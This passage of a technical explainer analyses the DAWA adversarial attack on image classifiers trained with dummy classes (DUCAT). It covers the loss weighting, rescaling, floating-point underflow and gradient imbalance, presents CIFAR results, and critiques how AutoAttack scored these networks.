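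A margin loss that multiplies each logit by its own probability was stronger than softmax weights. It was the strongest loss that Kumano and colleagues ran for 100 steps without picking target labels, and it left accuracy at 26.3%. The better losses differ only slightly, however, and all are much stronger than cross-entropy with equal weights. The tested networks had no dummy classes, so the results support the form of the weighting but cannot show how far it lowers DUCAT's accuracy.

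### Why the weight stays out of the gradient

DAWA's weight depends on the logits, which depend on the picture, so a backward pass would normally differentiate through the weight too. Yu and colleagues detach the weight, which makes the software use its current value but treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

Without this step, the attack could raise the loss by shifting weight from one label to the other. The value of the weighted sum shows how. With $c = 1$ and no rescaling, it equals

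$$-a\log p_y - (1-a)\log p_d = -\log(p_y + p_d) + H(a)$$

where $H(a) = -a \log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)$ is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is zero when one label has all the weight and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two are equal. In the example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged cross-entropy is 0.105 and the entropy is 0.349, so most of the loss has nothing to do with the probability of a wrong answer.

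If the gradient included the entropy, it would reward the attack for making the true label and its dummy equally likely. The pushes in the example would change from −0.089, −0.011 and +0.1 to −0.294, +0.194 and +0.1, so the dummy would rise almost twice as fast as the wrong class. Detaching the weight removes the entropy term and leaves the gradient of the merged cross-entropy. For other values of $c$ the match is not exact, but an attached weight still adds the unwanted reward for shifting weight. Yu and colleagues report no test of an attached weight, so the size of the effect on real networks is unknown.

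Detaching does not change the value of the loss, which still includes the entropy. This is harmless in DAWA, which never uses that value to choose its steps. But Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, halves its step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, and then returns to the picture with the highest loss so far. The merged cross-entropy would be a better loss for using two labels in Auto-PGD, since a rise in the weighted sum may come from the entropy alone.

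### One run of the attack

DAWA starts from a random point in the allowed range, and each iteration begins with a forward pass. If the merged margin is negative, the attack stops and returns the picture. Otherwise, it computes the weight from the current logits, then the loss, then the gradient. Both cross-entropies use the same logits, so an iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary PGD.

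The step size follows a cosine schedule. In the published algorithm, the size at iteration $k$ of $I$ is

$$\beta_k = \epsilon\,\big(1 + \cos(\pi k / I)\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at the usual 8 colour levels, a run of 100 iterations starts with steps of 16 levels. The steps shrink to 13.7 levels after 25 iterations, 8 after 50, 2.3 after 75 and close to zero at the end. This lets the attack cross the whole range early on and then settle. Unlike Auto-PGD, DAWA shortens its steps whether or not progress has stalled.

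Yu and colleagues' description of their experiments gives a formula twice as large, $2\epsilon(1 + \cos(\pi k/I))$. With this formula, every step in the first half of the run would be at least 16 levels long, the full width of the allowed range, so each one would send a colour value to one edge of that range. Anyone repeating the experiments needs to know which version produced the results.

The last ingredient is momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. The attack keeps a second picture, $\mu$, that takes the gradient steps, and moves the actual picture $x$ most of the way towards it:

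$$\mu_{k+1} = \Pi\big(\mu_k + \beta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{DAWA})\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(\mu_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

Suppose a colour value was 101 at the previous iteration and is 104 now, and the gradient step has taken $\mu$ to 108. The value rises by 0.75 × 4 plus 0.25 × 3, or 3.75 levels, to 107.75. If the gradient had reversed and taken $\mu$ to 100, the value would have fallen only to 101.75, because the earlier upward movement offsets part of the drop. Auto-PGD uses the same 0.75 and 0.25 split, but it takes each gradient step from the current picture $x$ and has no separate $\mu$.

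Most of this procedure comes from *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021), an older attack that DAWA's first author helped design for ordinary classifiers. LAFEAT has the same momentum rule and a similar stopping test, but its step size falls linearly from $2\epsilon$ to zero. It also has an adaptive weight, but on two parts of the network instead of two labels. It combines the final logits with an inner layer's prediction, and drops the inner layer at any step where that prediction is already wrong. DAWA adds the loss with two labels to avoid and the stopping test for the merged class.

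### Aiming at another class and its dummy

In the targeted variant, the attack picks a wrong class $t$ and tries to raise it. A DUCAT network has two outputs that count as class $t$, so there are two target labels, $t$ and $t + C$:

$$L_{target} = a \log p_t + (1-a) \log p_{t+C}$$

Maximising this loss pushes $z_t$ by $a - p_t$, $z_{t+C}$ by $1 - a - p_{t+C}$, and every other logit down by its own probability. These other logits include those of the true label and its dummy, so both go down whatever the weight is, and they no longer conflict.

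Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.80, dummy cat 0.10, "dog" 0.06 and dummy dog 0.04, and the attack targets the two dog labels. The true label, "cat", gets a weight of −0.80 and its dummy gets −0.10. The two dog labels share a total weight of +0.90.

The weight $a$ determines how "dog" and dummy dog share the push. Yu and colleagues define $a$ from the logits of the true label and its dummy and do not redefine it for the target pair. If their definition is applied literally, the difference between the logits of "cat" and dummy cat would determine how much of the push "dog" gets. With $c = 1$, that weight is 0.889, and the pushes are +0.83 on "dog" and +0.07 on dummy dog. A weight calculated from the dog pair itself would be 0.6 and would give +0.54 and +0.36.

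Either weight raises both outputs. The condition for this is $p_t < a < 1 - p_{t+C}$, which here allows any weight $a$ between 0.06 and 0.96. This range is wider than in the untargeted variant because the target pair starts with a low probability, while the true pair starts with a high one. The choice of weight therefore matters much less in the targeted variant, at least until the attack is close to success.

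Yu and colleagues' extended attack, DAWA-mt, combines untargeted and targeted runs over 1,000 iterations in total. On CIFAR-10, that is enough for one untargeted run of 100 iterations and a targeted run of 100 for each of the nine wrong classes.

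## What happens when the labels' gradients differ in size or lose precision?

The pushes in DAWA's loss assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can erase a push altogether. The pushes also act on logits, while the attack can change only pixels, and one logit may respond to a pixel far more strongly than another. DAWA rescales the logits, which partly protects against rounding, but its weights don't account for how strongly each logit responds.

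### Rounding a probability up to 1

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The next number above 1 that this format can represent is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ higher, so adding a positive number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1.

Software typically computes the true label's probability as $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the sum of $e^{z_i - z_y}$ over the other labels. For a confident network, $r$ is almost equal to the other labels' total probability. Once that total falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the computed probability of the true label is exactly 1. Cross-entropy pushes the true logit by $p_y - 1$, so this push becomes exactly zero. With a single wrong label, the pushes are:

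| True logit minus wrong logit | Exact push on true label | 32-bit push on true label | 32-bit push on wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6.7 × 10⁻³ | −6.7 × 10⁻³ | +6.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | −3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | +4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 104 | −6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

A small gradient is harmless in itself because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. Problems arise when a label's gradient vanishes or rounding flips a sign. At a logit gap of 17, the attack still raises the wrong logit but no longer accounts for the true one. At 104, the whole gradient is zero and the image stops changing.

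Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, found this complete failure in a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, whose top two logits were thousands apart. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. The margin loss, which has no exponentials to underflow, lowered accuracy to 40.07%.

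Few networks have such large gaps. In a network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, the gaps were below 10, so its gradients did not vanish.

### Dividing by the top gap

Yu and Xu's remedy is the MIFPE loss, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy:

$$L_{MIFPE} = L_{CE}\left(\frac{t\,z}{(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})_{\text{detached}}},\ y\right)$$

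Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest logits, and $t$ is usually 1. Suppose the true label has a logit of 40 and two wrong labels have logits of 20 and 10. The wrong labels' total probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the true label's probability rounds to 1 and its gradient rounds to 0. Dividing the logits by 20, the gap between the largest two, gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The loss gradient with respect to the true label's rescaled logit is then 0.63 − 1 = −0.37.

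The gap has to be detached, as DAWA's weight is. Otherwise, the rescaled distance between the top two logits would be 1 for every image, and the gradient would be zero for a classifier with two labels.

Yu and Xu compared MIFPE with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, giving each 100 steps and the same step sizes and momentum. MIFPE was the strongest on every model they tested. The TRADES network's accuracy was 55.21% under cross-entropy, 53.94% under the margin loss and 53.22% under MIFPE. The best published ensemble reduced it to 53.08%, using at least 4,900 iterations.

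Yu and Xu attribute the gain to smaller rounding errors even where the gradient does not vanish. One of their experiments makes this doubtful. They ran PGD on the TRADES network in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the network's measured robustness hardly changed. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic, so if these errors had been limiting the attack, the extra precision should have strengthened it. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a practical solution.

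Rescaling also changes the gradient in exact arithmetic, because it changes how the upward push is split between the wrong labels. Take ten labels, with the true logit at 10, the largest wrong logit at 5 and the other eight at 0. The label with the largest wrong logit gets 95% of the upward push before rescaling and 25% after it. If the logits are instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0, its share rises from 14% to 36%. MIFPE thus avoids both putting nearly all the push on one wrong label and spreading it almost evenly. This may account for much of its advantage on ordinary networks. It is also consistent with another experiment by Yu and Xu, in which the attack grew stronger as they let more logits contribute to the gradient.

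As the attack nears success, the upward push is again concentrated on fewer labels. If the rival is 0.1 behind and the third label is 2 behind, dividing by 0.1 puts the third label 20 units behind, so almost all of the push goes to the rival, as with the margin loss.

### The search for the best scale

MIFPE's value of $t = 1$ came from experiments. Yu later looked for a theoretical optimum in four cases: untargeted and targeted attacks, each before and after success. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the analysis concentrates on the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two logits. If $\eta$ is the largest possible rounding error, the relative error in that part is at most

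$$\frac{\eta}{\left|k\,(1-p_{(1)})\,\nabla_x (z_{(2)} - z_{(1)})\right|}, \qquad k = \frac{t}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the leading label's probability after rescaling. A larger $t$ increases $k$ but brings $p_{(1)}$ closer to 1, so the best value lies in between. With only two labels, it is about 1.28. With nine equally close rivals, it is about 2.1, and with one close rival and eight that are three times as far behind, about 0.9. There is no closed formula for the optimum, because the probabilities in the equation depend on $t$ themselves. A targeted attack that has already succeeded leads to the same equation.

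The other two cases give very different answers. According to the analysis, the error bound keeps falling as $t$ grows, until the exponentials underflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, the recommended value is

$$t^* = \max\left\{1,\ 103.28\,\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_j}\right\}$$

where $j$ is the target label in a targeted attack and the true label in an untargeted one. If the leading logit is 4, the second is 3 and the target's is 0, then $t^*$ is about 26.

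Yu tested recalculating $t$ at every step on 30 models, using only untargeted attacks. This never lowered accuracy by as much as 0.2 points more than a fixed $t$ of 1 did, and it was slightly less effective on both ImageNet models. All runs used one random seed, so some of these differences may be chance. The step sizes may matter more. MIFPE left one ImageNet model with 29.60% accuracy in the 2023 experiments, where the steps shrank linearly, and 30.06% in the later ones, which used a cosine schedule.

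Yu and colleagues cite this analysis to justify setting $t$ to 1 in DAWA, since 1 is close to the optimum. This is reasonable for the untargeted attack but not for the targeted variant, where the recommended value can be many times larger and no experiment has compared the two values.

### What rescaling does to DAWA's weights

DAWA computes both of its cross-entropies from rescaled logits but its weight from the original ones. Without rescaling, a weight with $c = 1$ makes DAWA's gradient identical to that of cross-entropy on the merged class. With rescaling, the merged class needs a weight of

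$$a_{merged} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_y - z_d)/(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})}}$$

DAWA matches this only when $c$ happens to equal 1 divided by the gap between the top two logits. At the start of an attack on DUCAT, those two are probably the true label and its dummy. Their rescaled gap is then always 1, so the merged-class weights stay at 0.731 for the leader and 0.269 for the other, however large or small the lead is. DAWA's weights still vary with the original gap. These are its pushes with $c = 1$:

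| Logits of true label, dummy, wrong class | DAWA's weight on true label | Push on true label | Push on dummy | Push on wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.88 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.73 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| 3.2, 3, 2 | 0.55 | +0.18 | −0.18 | +0.002 |

The two weights match exactly in the second row, where the gap is 1. For a network that fits DUCAT's training targets perfectly, the gap starts at about 1.1, so the weights are close, at 0.75 and 0.731. In the first row, the dummy rises only because of the rescaling, but this does little harm while the true label is so far ahead.

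The last row is worse because the attack raises the true label, which is already in the lead, and hardly raises the wrong class. Dividing by a gap of 0.2 puts the wrong class six units behind the true label and gives the true label a probability of 0.73. The attack lowers a label only if the label's weight exceeds its probability, and the true label's weight is 0.55.

The problem partly corrects itself. If each logit moved as the loss pushes it, the true label's lead would grow until it reached $1/c$, where the label's weight is about 0.73, and a larger lead would shrink. With $c = 0.1$, the lead would settle near 10 logits, which is far too much. With $c = 2$, it would settle near 0.5. With $c = 100$, it would settle near 0.01, and a wrong class one logit behind would be 100 units behind after rescaling and get almost no push. This may help explain why moderate values of $c$ worked best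 for Yu and colleagues, although they do not report how the lead changes during an attack.

Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two also gives a merged class little protection against rounding. Suppose the true label has a logit of 21.1, its dummy 20 and the best wrong class 0. Dividing by 1.1 leaves the wrong class about 19 units behind, so the pair's combined probability still rounds to 1. Dividing by the merged margin would make more sense, because the strongest output outside the pair would then always be one unit behind. Yu and colleagues do not test this version.

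### When one logit drowns out another

Even with exact arithmetic, a loss that combines several logits can mislead an attack. If $r$ is the strongest wrong label, the gradient of the margin loss has two terms, one for raising the logit of $r$ and one for lowering the true logit:

$$\nabla_x L_{margin} = \nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$$

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that when the margin loss's two terms push a pixel in opposite directions and one is much larger, the larger term decides the direction. Following the larger term would be right if both logits changed at a constant rate over the whole allowed range. In a real network, however, its effect may fade after a short distance, while following the smaller term in the opposite direction would have led to a wrong answer. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the input starts at 0 and may move by up to 2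 either way. The margin loss drives it to +2, where the classifier is still right, although the classifier is wrong at −2.

The imbalance ratio uses only the pixels where the terms disagree. It compares the total gradient size over the pixels each term dominates, dividing the larger total by the smaller. Four defences had much higher ratios than standard adversarial training, and on all four, an attack that only raised the strongest wrong logit beat one that used the full margin. A high ratio is a warning sign, but it does not predict how much an attack overestimates robustness.

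The margin decomposition attack works in two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it uses only one of the margin loss's two terms, switching terms at each restart. For the other 80, it uses the full loss. In each stage, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and shrinks to zero. The table shows the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for three of the imbalanced defences and for standard adversarial training.

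| Defence | PGD | Auto-PGD with DLR | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 51.82 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 51.22 | 44.70 | 44.45 |

The 28-point drop in the first row overstates the benefit of separating the terms, because the two attacks also used different step sizes. PGD took fixed steps of 0.8 colour levels, whereas margin decomposition started with steps of 16. Auto-PGD also starts with steps of 16, and margin decomposition beat it by about 8 points. AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks, was stronger than margin decomposition, so imbalance is mainly a problem for evaluations that rely on a single untargeted attack.

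Running the attack for longer with the same loss did not solve the problem, as 100 restarts of 400 steps each still left the adversarial interpolation network with 70.70% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 pictures. Adding momentum made PGD slightly weaker on three of the four imbalanced defences. *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, covers 24 defences. On 11 of them, margin decomposition left accuracy more than a percentage point lower than the best other single attack did.

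One cause is label smoothing, a training method that moves some of the target probability from the true label to all the others. When Ma and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell from 44.70% to 44.54% under the margin decomposition attack, so the apparent gain in robustness was false. DUCAT also uses soft labels, but it moves the probability to one dummy class rather than to the wrong classes, so this result does not show that DUCAT has the same problem.

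Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) note in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* that cross-entropy and DLR also combine several logits and can suffer from the same imbalance as the margin loss. DAWA's loss also combines several logits, and its weights cannot correct for the imbalance because they depend only on the logits' values.

In the second row of the table of DAWA's pushes, the true label gets −0.07 and the dummy −0.02. If raising one pixel slightly would raise the true logit by 1 unit, lower the dummy's by 5 and leave the wrong class's unchanged, the true label contributes −0.07 to that pixel's gradient and the dummy contributes +0.12 (before rounding, its push is −0.024). The total is positive, so the attack raises the pixel, which raises the leading true logit even though the true label has almost three times the dummy's weight. Yu and colleagues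 do not measure gradient sizes in DUCAT networks, so it is unclear how often this happens.

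## How much does weighting both labels lower measured robustness?

Yu and colleagues tested DAWA on DUCAT networks trained in six ways, and robust accuracy was far lower under DAWA than under AutoAttack in every case. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 58.61% to 29.52%. Wang and colleagues had tested all six kinds of network without dummy classes, and measured higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the DUCAT networks had under DAWA, so the defence seems to have made the networks easier to attack.

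### Results on six networks

Each network combines DUCAT with one of three adversarial training methods. PGD-AT is the standard method of Mądry and colleagues. MART puts extra emphasis on pictures that the network misclassifies. Consistency-AT takes two random variations of a picture, such as different crops, attacks both, and trains the network to make similar predictions for them. Yu and colleagues attacked all three combinations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 8/255.

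They compared DAWA with four attacks that ignore the link between a label and its dummy: PGD with cross-entropy, C&W (the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner), MIFPE and AutoAttack. They report that all the 100-step attacks used the same cosine schedule and momentum, and that each kept the best altered picture it found. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of iterations in brackets.

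| Training with DUCAT | No attack | PGD (100) | C&W (100) | MIFPE (100) | AutoAttack (4,900) | DAWA (100) | DAWA-mt (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 88.81 | 62.71 | 73.03 | 65.14 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65 | 57.81 | 58.23 | 56.76 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51 | 63.80 | 74.90 | 66.59 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 70.71 | 29.56 | 48.60 | 28.54 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
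| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73 | 34.32 | 29.66 | 29.44 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29 | 30.73 | 49.95 | 30.30 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

In the first row, the network correctly labels 8,881 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures without an attack. AutoAttack breaks 3,020 of those, a success rate of 34%, and DAWA-mt breaks 5,929, or 67%. Counting a picture as broken if either attack succeeds could lower the remaining accuracy further, because each attack may find changes that the other misses.

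The C&W results fit the explanation that the dummy class absorbs attacks, since the margin loss raises the score of only the highest-scoring wrong class, usually the dummy. On the PGD-AT and Consistency-AT networks, C&W left accuracy 10 to 19 points higher than PGD did. On the MART networks, C&W was about as strong as PGD on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy nearly 5 points more on CIFAR-100.

The MART networks also lost the least when Yu and colleagues switched from AutoAttack to DAWA-mt, about 10 points on each dataset. Perhaps the dummy is a less dominant second choice in these networks and so would divert ordinary attacks less. On CIFAR-10, the smaller drop moves MART from the least robust of the three defences under AutoAttack to the most robust under DAWA-mt, while PGD-AT with DUCAT falls from first to last.

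### Less robust than without dummy classes

Wang and colleagues also trained each network without DUCAT and ran AutoAttack on it. The next table compares those results with the DAWA-mt results for the DUCAT networks. The last two columns show how many percentage points the DUCAT network is above or below the ordinary one.

| Training | Ordinary network, AutoAttack | DUCAT network, DAWA-mt | Difference in robust accuracy | Difference in clean accuracy |
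|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 46.74 | 29.52 | −17.22 | +5.89 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70 | 39.83 | −6.87 | +2.72 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72 | 31.32 | −16.40 | +6.09 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 25.02 | 10.55 | −14.47 | +14.15 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00 | 17.33 | −7.67 | +6.90 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39 | 14.21 | −11.18 | +13.76 |

All six DUCAT networks have lower robust accuracy than their ordinary versions, and would still be 4 to 15 points lower with the 100-step DAWA results. However, the two robust-accuracy columns come from different attacks, and both are upper bounds. DUCAT's low figure shows that the network is weak, but a better attack might also lower the ordinary network's AutoAttack figure.

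The two networks in the first row would be equally robust only if the ordinary network's true robust accuracy were at least 17 points below AutoAttack's figure. When Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks on ten conventional CIFAR-10 models, they measured accuracies at most one point below AutoAttack's. The gaps for MART are smaller, but 7 points is still several times more than stronger attacks usually lower the figure for this kind of network. So DUCAT almost certainly reduces robustness against an attacker who knows which outputs belong together.

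These results weaken the claim by Wang and colleagues that DUCAT breaks the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the table, the networks that gained the most clean accuracy also tended to lose the most robust accuracy, as that trade-off would predict. The exchange is also poor compared with other defences. Wang and colleagues' own comparison of CIFAR-10 methods includes VFD, a 2024 method that trains a robust network to imitate the features of a more accurate one, with 88.30% clean accuracy and 46.60% under AutoAttack. PGD-AT with DUCAT has half a point more clean accuracy and about 17 points less robust accuracy.

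The networks may have become less robust because of the mix of images they were trained on rather than the dummy classes. PGD-AT normally trains only on attacked images, but in the last 25 epochs of DUCAT's CIFAR-10 training, half of the training loss comes from unaltered ones. That change alone would probably raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. Training a network with ordinary classes on the same mix in those epochs would show how much of the drop in robustness comes from the mix.

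The training attack is another likely cause. Wang and colleagues define it as a search for a change that makes a wrong label the strongest of the $C$ original outputs, whether or not that label also beats the dummy. Adversarial training mostly protects a network against the kinds of pictures it trains on, and DUCAT never deliberately trains on cats that an attack has pushed away from both "cat" and dummy cat. The network may even lose some of the protection it gained in earlier epochs. Wang and colleagues also kept the version from each run that had the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. This is normal practice, but here it may favour a version in which the dummies absorb that attack especially well.

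Yu and colleagues did not test DAWA on several DUCAT networks. One was the combination with TRADES, where adding DUCAT raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.62% to 48.17% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that TRADES suits DUCAT poorly because it generates its training images with a different loss, which focuses on the area near the decision boundary. The larger WideResNet-28-10 networks and those for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were also left out. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet trained with PGD-AT and DUCAT had 58.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the smaller network's 58.61%.

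Larger changes to the pictures are also untested, and the older results for them now look doubtful. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with changes of up to 32/255, which lets each colour value move within a range about a quarter of the scale wide. It left the ordinary PGD-AT network with 0.39% accuracy and the DUCAT version with 6.74%. They took this as evidence that the DUCAT network had learned the features of attacked pictures in a more general way. But no DUCAT network had trained on changes nearly that large, and Yu and colleagues' results at 8/255 suggest a simpler explanation, which is that some of the attacks were still ending in the dummy class.

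### Which part of DAWA made the difference?

DAWA differs from plain PGD in its second label to avoid, its adaptive weight, the rescaling of the logits, the step sizes, the momentum and the stopping test. MIFPE is a closer comparison because it rescales the logits in the same way and, according to Yu and colleagues, used the same steps and momentum. However, it has only the true label to avoid. On the PGD-AT network for CIFAR-10, measured robustness was 65.14% under MIFPE and 32.01% under DAWA. The gap on the other CIFAR-10 networks was 16 points for MART and 33 for Consistency-AT, and on CIFAR-100 it was between 9 and 12 points.

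So neither rescaling, the steps nor the momentum is enough to break the defence. On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, MIFPE was slightly weaker than PGD. This makes sense if the dummy is the closest rival, because MIFPE concentrates its upward push on that rival as the gap narrows.

The comparison does not show that rescaling is useless when the attack has two labels to avoid, because rescaling could help DAWA on some pictures and hurt it on others. Running DAWA without rescaling would measure the net effect, but Yu and colleagues do not report such a run.

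They tested the constant $c$ by running the untargeted attack for 100 iterations on the three CIFAR-10 networks. The best value mentioned earlier, about 2 ($10^{0.3}$), is for the PGD-AT network. The attack gradually weakened as $c$ rose above that value, and it was clearly weaker at $c = 100$, which amounts to a hard switch.

This supports a smooth weight over a hard switch. It is weaker evidence on whether the weight has to be adaptive at all, because the experiment has no baseline with both weights fixed at 0.5. The lowest value, $c = 0.1$, comes close to one, and it did worse than the best moderate values. Kumano and colleagues found that equal weights did much worse in groups of five labels, but the difference may be smaller here because a pair has fewer labels to raise by mistake.

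Choosing $c$ on the same networks used to test the attack is mostly harmless, because anyone can verify an attack's successes, though it would be a problem for a defence. Tuning gives DAWA a small advantage over attacks not tuned for these networks, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference of 33 points.

The effect of DAWA's stopping test for the merged class is harder to rule out. Yu and colleagues write that every attack kept its best picture, but they don't say how they chose it. If MIFPE and C&W kept the first picture in which any output overtook the true label, many of those pictures would be in the dummy class, and later steps that might have reached a class that was actually wrong would not count. Part of the gap between MIFPE and DAWA would then come from the test for success rather than the loss.

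Plain PGD gives some reason to think that the loss matters more than the stopping rule. PGD normally runs all its steps and returns the final image without checking for success, so early stopping can't explain why the PGD-AT network still had 62.71% robust accuracy under this attack. A fair test would run MIFPE with DAWA's stopping rule, which requires no change to MIFPE's loss.

### Did AutoAttack stop at the dummy class?

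The same question applies to the 58.61% robustness measured with AutoAttack, the figure that made DUCAT look so strong. AutoAttack's public code checks whether the network's largest output is for the true label. If it isn't, the code marks the picture as broken, saves the altered version and skips that picture in all later attacks.

Suppose an evaluator gives this code a DUCAT network with its 20 raw outputs. AutoAttack begins with untargeted Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which changes the network's label for a picture of a cat from "cat" to "dummy cat". The code counts this as a successful attack and doesn't run AutoAttack's other three attacks on that picture. Afterwards, the evaluator converts the network's outputs to the ten real labels, which turns "dummy cat" back into "cat", and counts the picture as robust.

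A picture can even drop out before the attack starts. If the network already puts an unaltered cat in the dummy class, the code treats the picture as already misclassified and never changes it. The system still labels the picture correctly, so the picture raises robust accuracy without being attacked.

This could matter a lot, because the second part of AutoAttack is much better suited to attacking DUCAT than the first. At most one of its nine targeted runs can aim at the true label's dummy, so at least eight would push the image towards an output that counts as wrong. Yu and colleagues' claim that all of AutoAttack's parts share the same flawed objective is therefore too strong for the targeted runs, though the loss in those runs does little to hold the dummy's output down while a wrong class's output rises.

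Wang and colleagues do not say whether AutoAttack stopped at the dummy class. Their threat model suggests that it did, because it gives the attacker all $2C$ outputs but treats the conversion to real labels as outside the network. If so, the gap between 58.61% and 29.52% comes from both a loss that pushes pictures into the dummy class and a success test that ends the search once they get there. Yu and colleagues' comparison does not separate these two effects.

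The documentation for *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. It would help to know whether any of these checks raised a warning for DUCAT.

Running AutoAttack on merged outputs would avoid the problem. The evaluator would replace each pair of logits with the larger of the two:

$$m_k = \max(z_k,\ z_{k+C}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, C$$

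The network then has ten outputs again, one for each real label, and the ordinary success condition on $m$ is the same as the merged condition on $z$. AutoAttack could run without further changes. It would never count the dummy cat label as a wrong answer, and each targeted run would aim at another real class through the higher of that class's two outputs.

Gradients pass through this maximum. Cross-entropy on the merged outputs lowers the higher member of the true pair and gives the lower member no gradient, whereas DAWA's hard switch raises the lower member. The attack may still alternate between the two members if the lower one responds to the same pixels as the wrong classes.

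The evaluator could also merge each pair by adding its probabilities, which gives a smoother gradient but can produce a different label from the system's. If "cat" and dummy cat both have a logit of 2, their combined score is $\log(e^2 + e^2) \approx 2.7$. If "dog" has a logit of 2.5 and dummy dog has a very low one, their combined score is about 2.5. The merged prediction is then "cat", while the real system picks the single highest output, which is "dog". The maximum is therefore safer for deciding when an attack has succeeded, even if the sum provides the gradient.

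AutoAttack on merged outputs is the most important baseline missing from the DAWA experiments. If it also lowered measured robustness to about 30%, evaluators could handle dummy classes with a small change to the network they pass to an existing tool. If measured robustness stayed near 50%, that would be good evidence that the adaptive weights make a large difference. Neither result would change the main finding, since DAWA's successful attacks on DUCAT are real whether or not another method could have found them.

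### Numbers that do not match

The overview figure in Yu and colleagues' paper gives different results from the main table for the PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10. The figure shows 35.60% for DAWA and 26.42% for DAWA-mt, while the table shows 32.01% and 29.52%. One simple change of settings is unlikely to explain this, because DAWA is 3.6 points stronger in the table and DAWA-mt is 3.1 points weaker. As a result, the benefit of DAWA-mt's extra iterations is 9.2 points in the figure but 2.5 in the table.

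The clean, PGD and AutoAttack columns of the table also appear to come from the earlier paper, since the results for all six networks match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs, and their PGD took constant steps of 2 colour levels. New runs with a cosine schedule and momentum would be very unlikely to give the same eighteen numbers. The PGD results were therefore probably not produced with the shared settings that Yu and colleagues describe, so MIFPE is a better comparison for DAWA than PGD is.

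It also does not specify how many networks DAWA attacked. If Yu and colleagues used one network for each combination, they compared single results with averages. DUCAT is sensitive to details of its training, so individual networks may vary more than is usual for adversarial training. This variation could affect comparisons where the difference is only a point or two, such as the one between the PGD-AT and Consistency-AT networks under DAWA-mt.

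Besides giving two conflicting formulas for the step size, the published algorithm starts the momentum picture $\mu$ at zero, which is all black. If the algorithm is followed literally, the first gradient step can raise a colour value in $\mu$ to at most 16 levels. The projection then moves any value that was above 24 in the original picture to the bottom of its allowed range, whatever the gradient is. The zero start is probably a misprint, and it would waste only the first of the 100 iterations.

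These discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion that the defence fails. Even the weakest DAWA result for the PGD-AT network, 35.60%, is 23 points below AutoAttack's result and 11 points below the result for the ordinary network.

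## May the attacker know which labels belong together?

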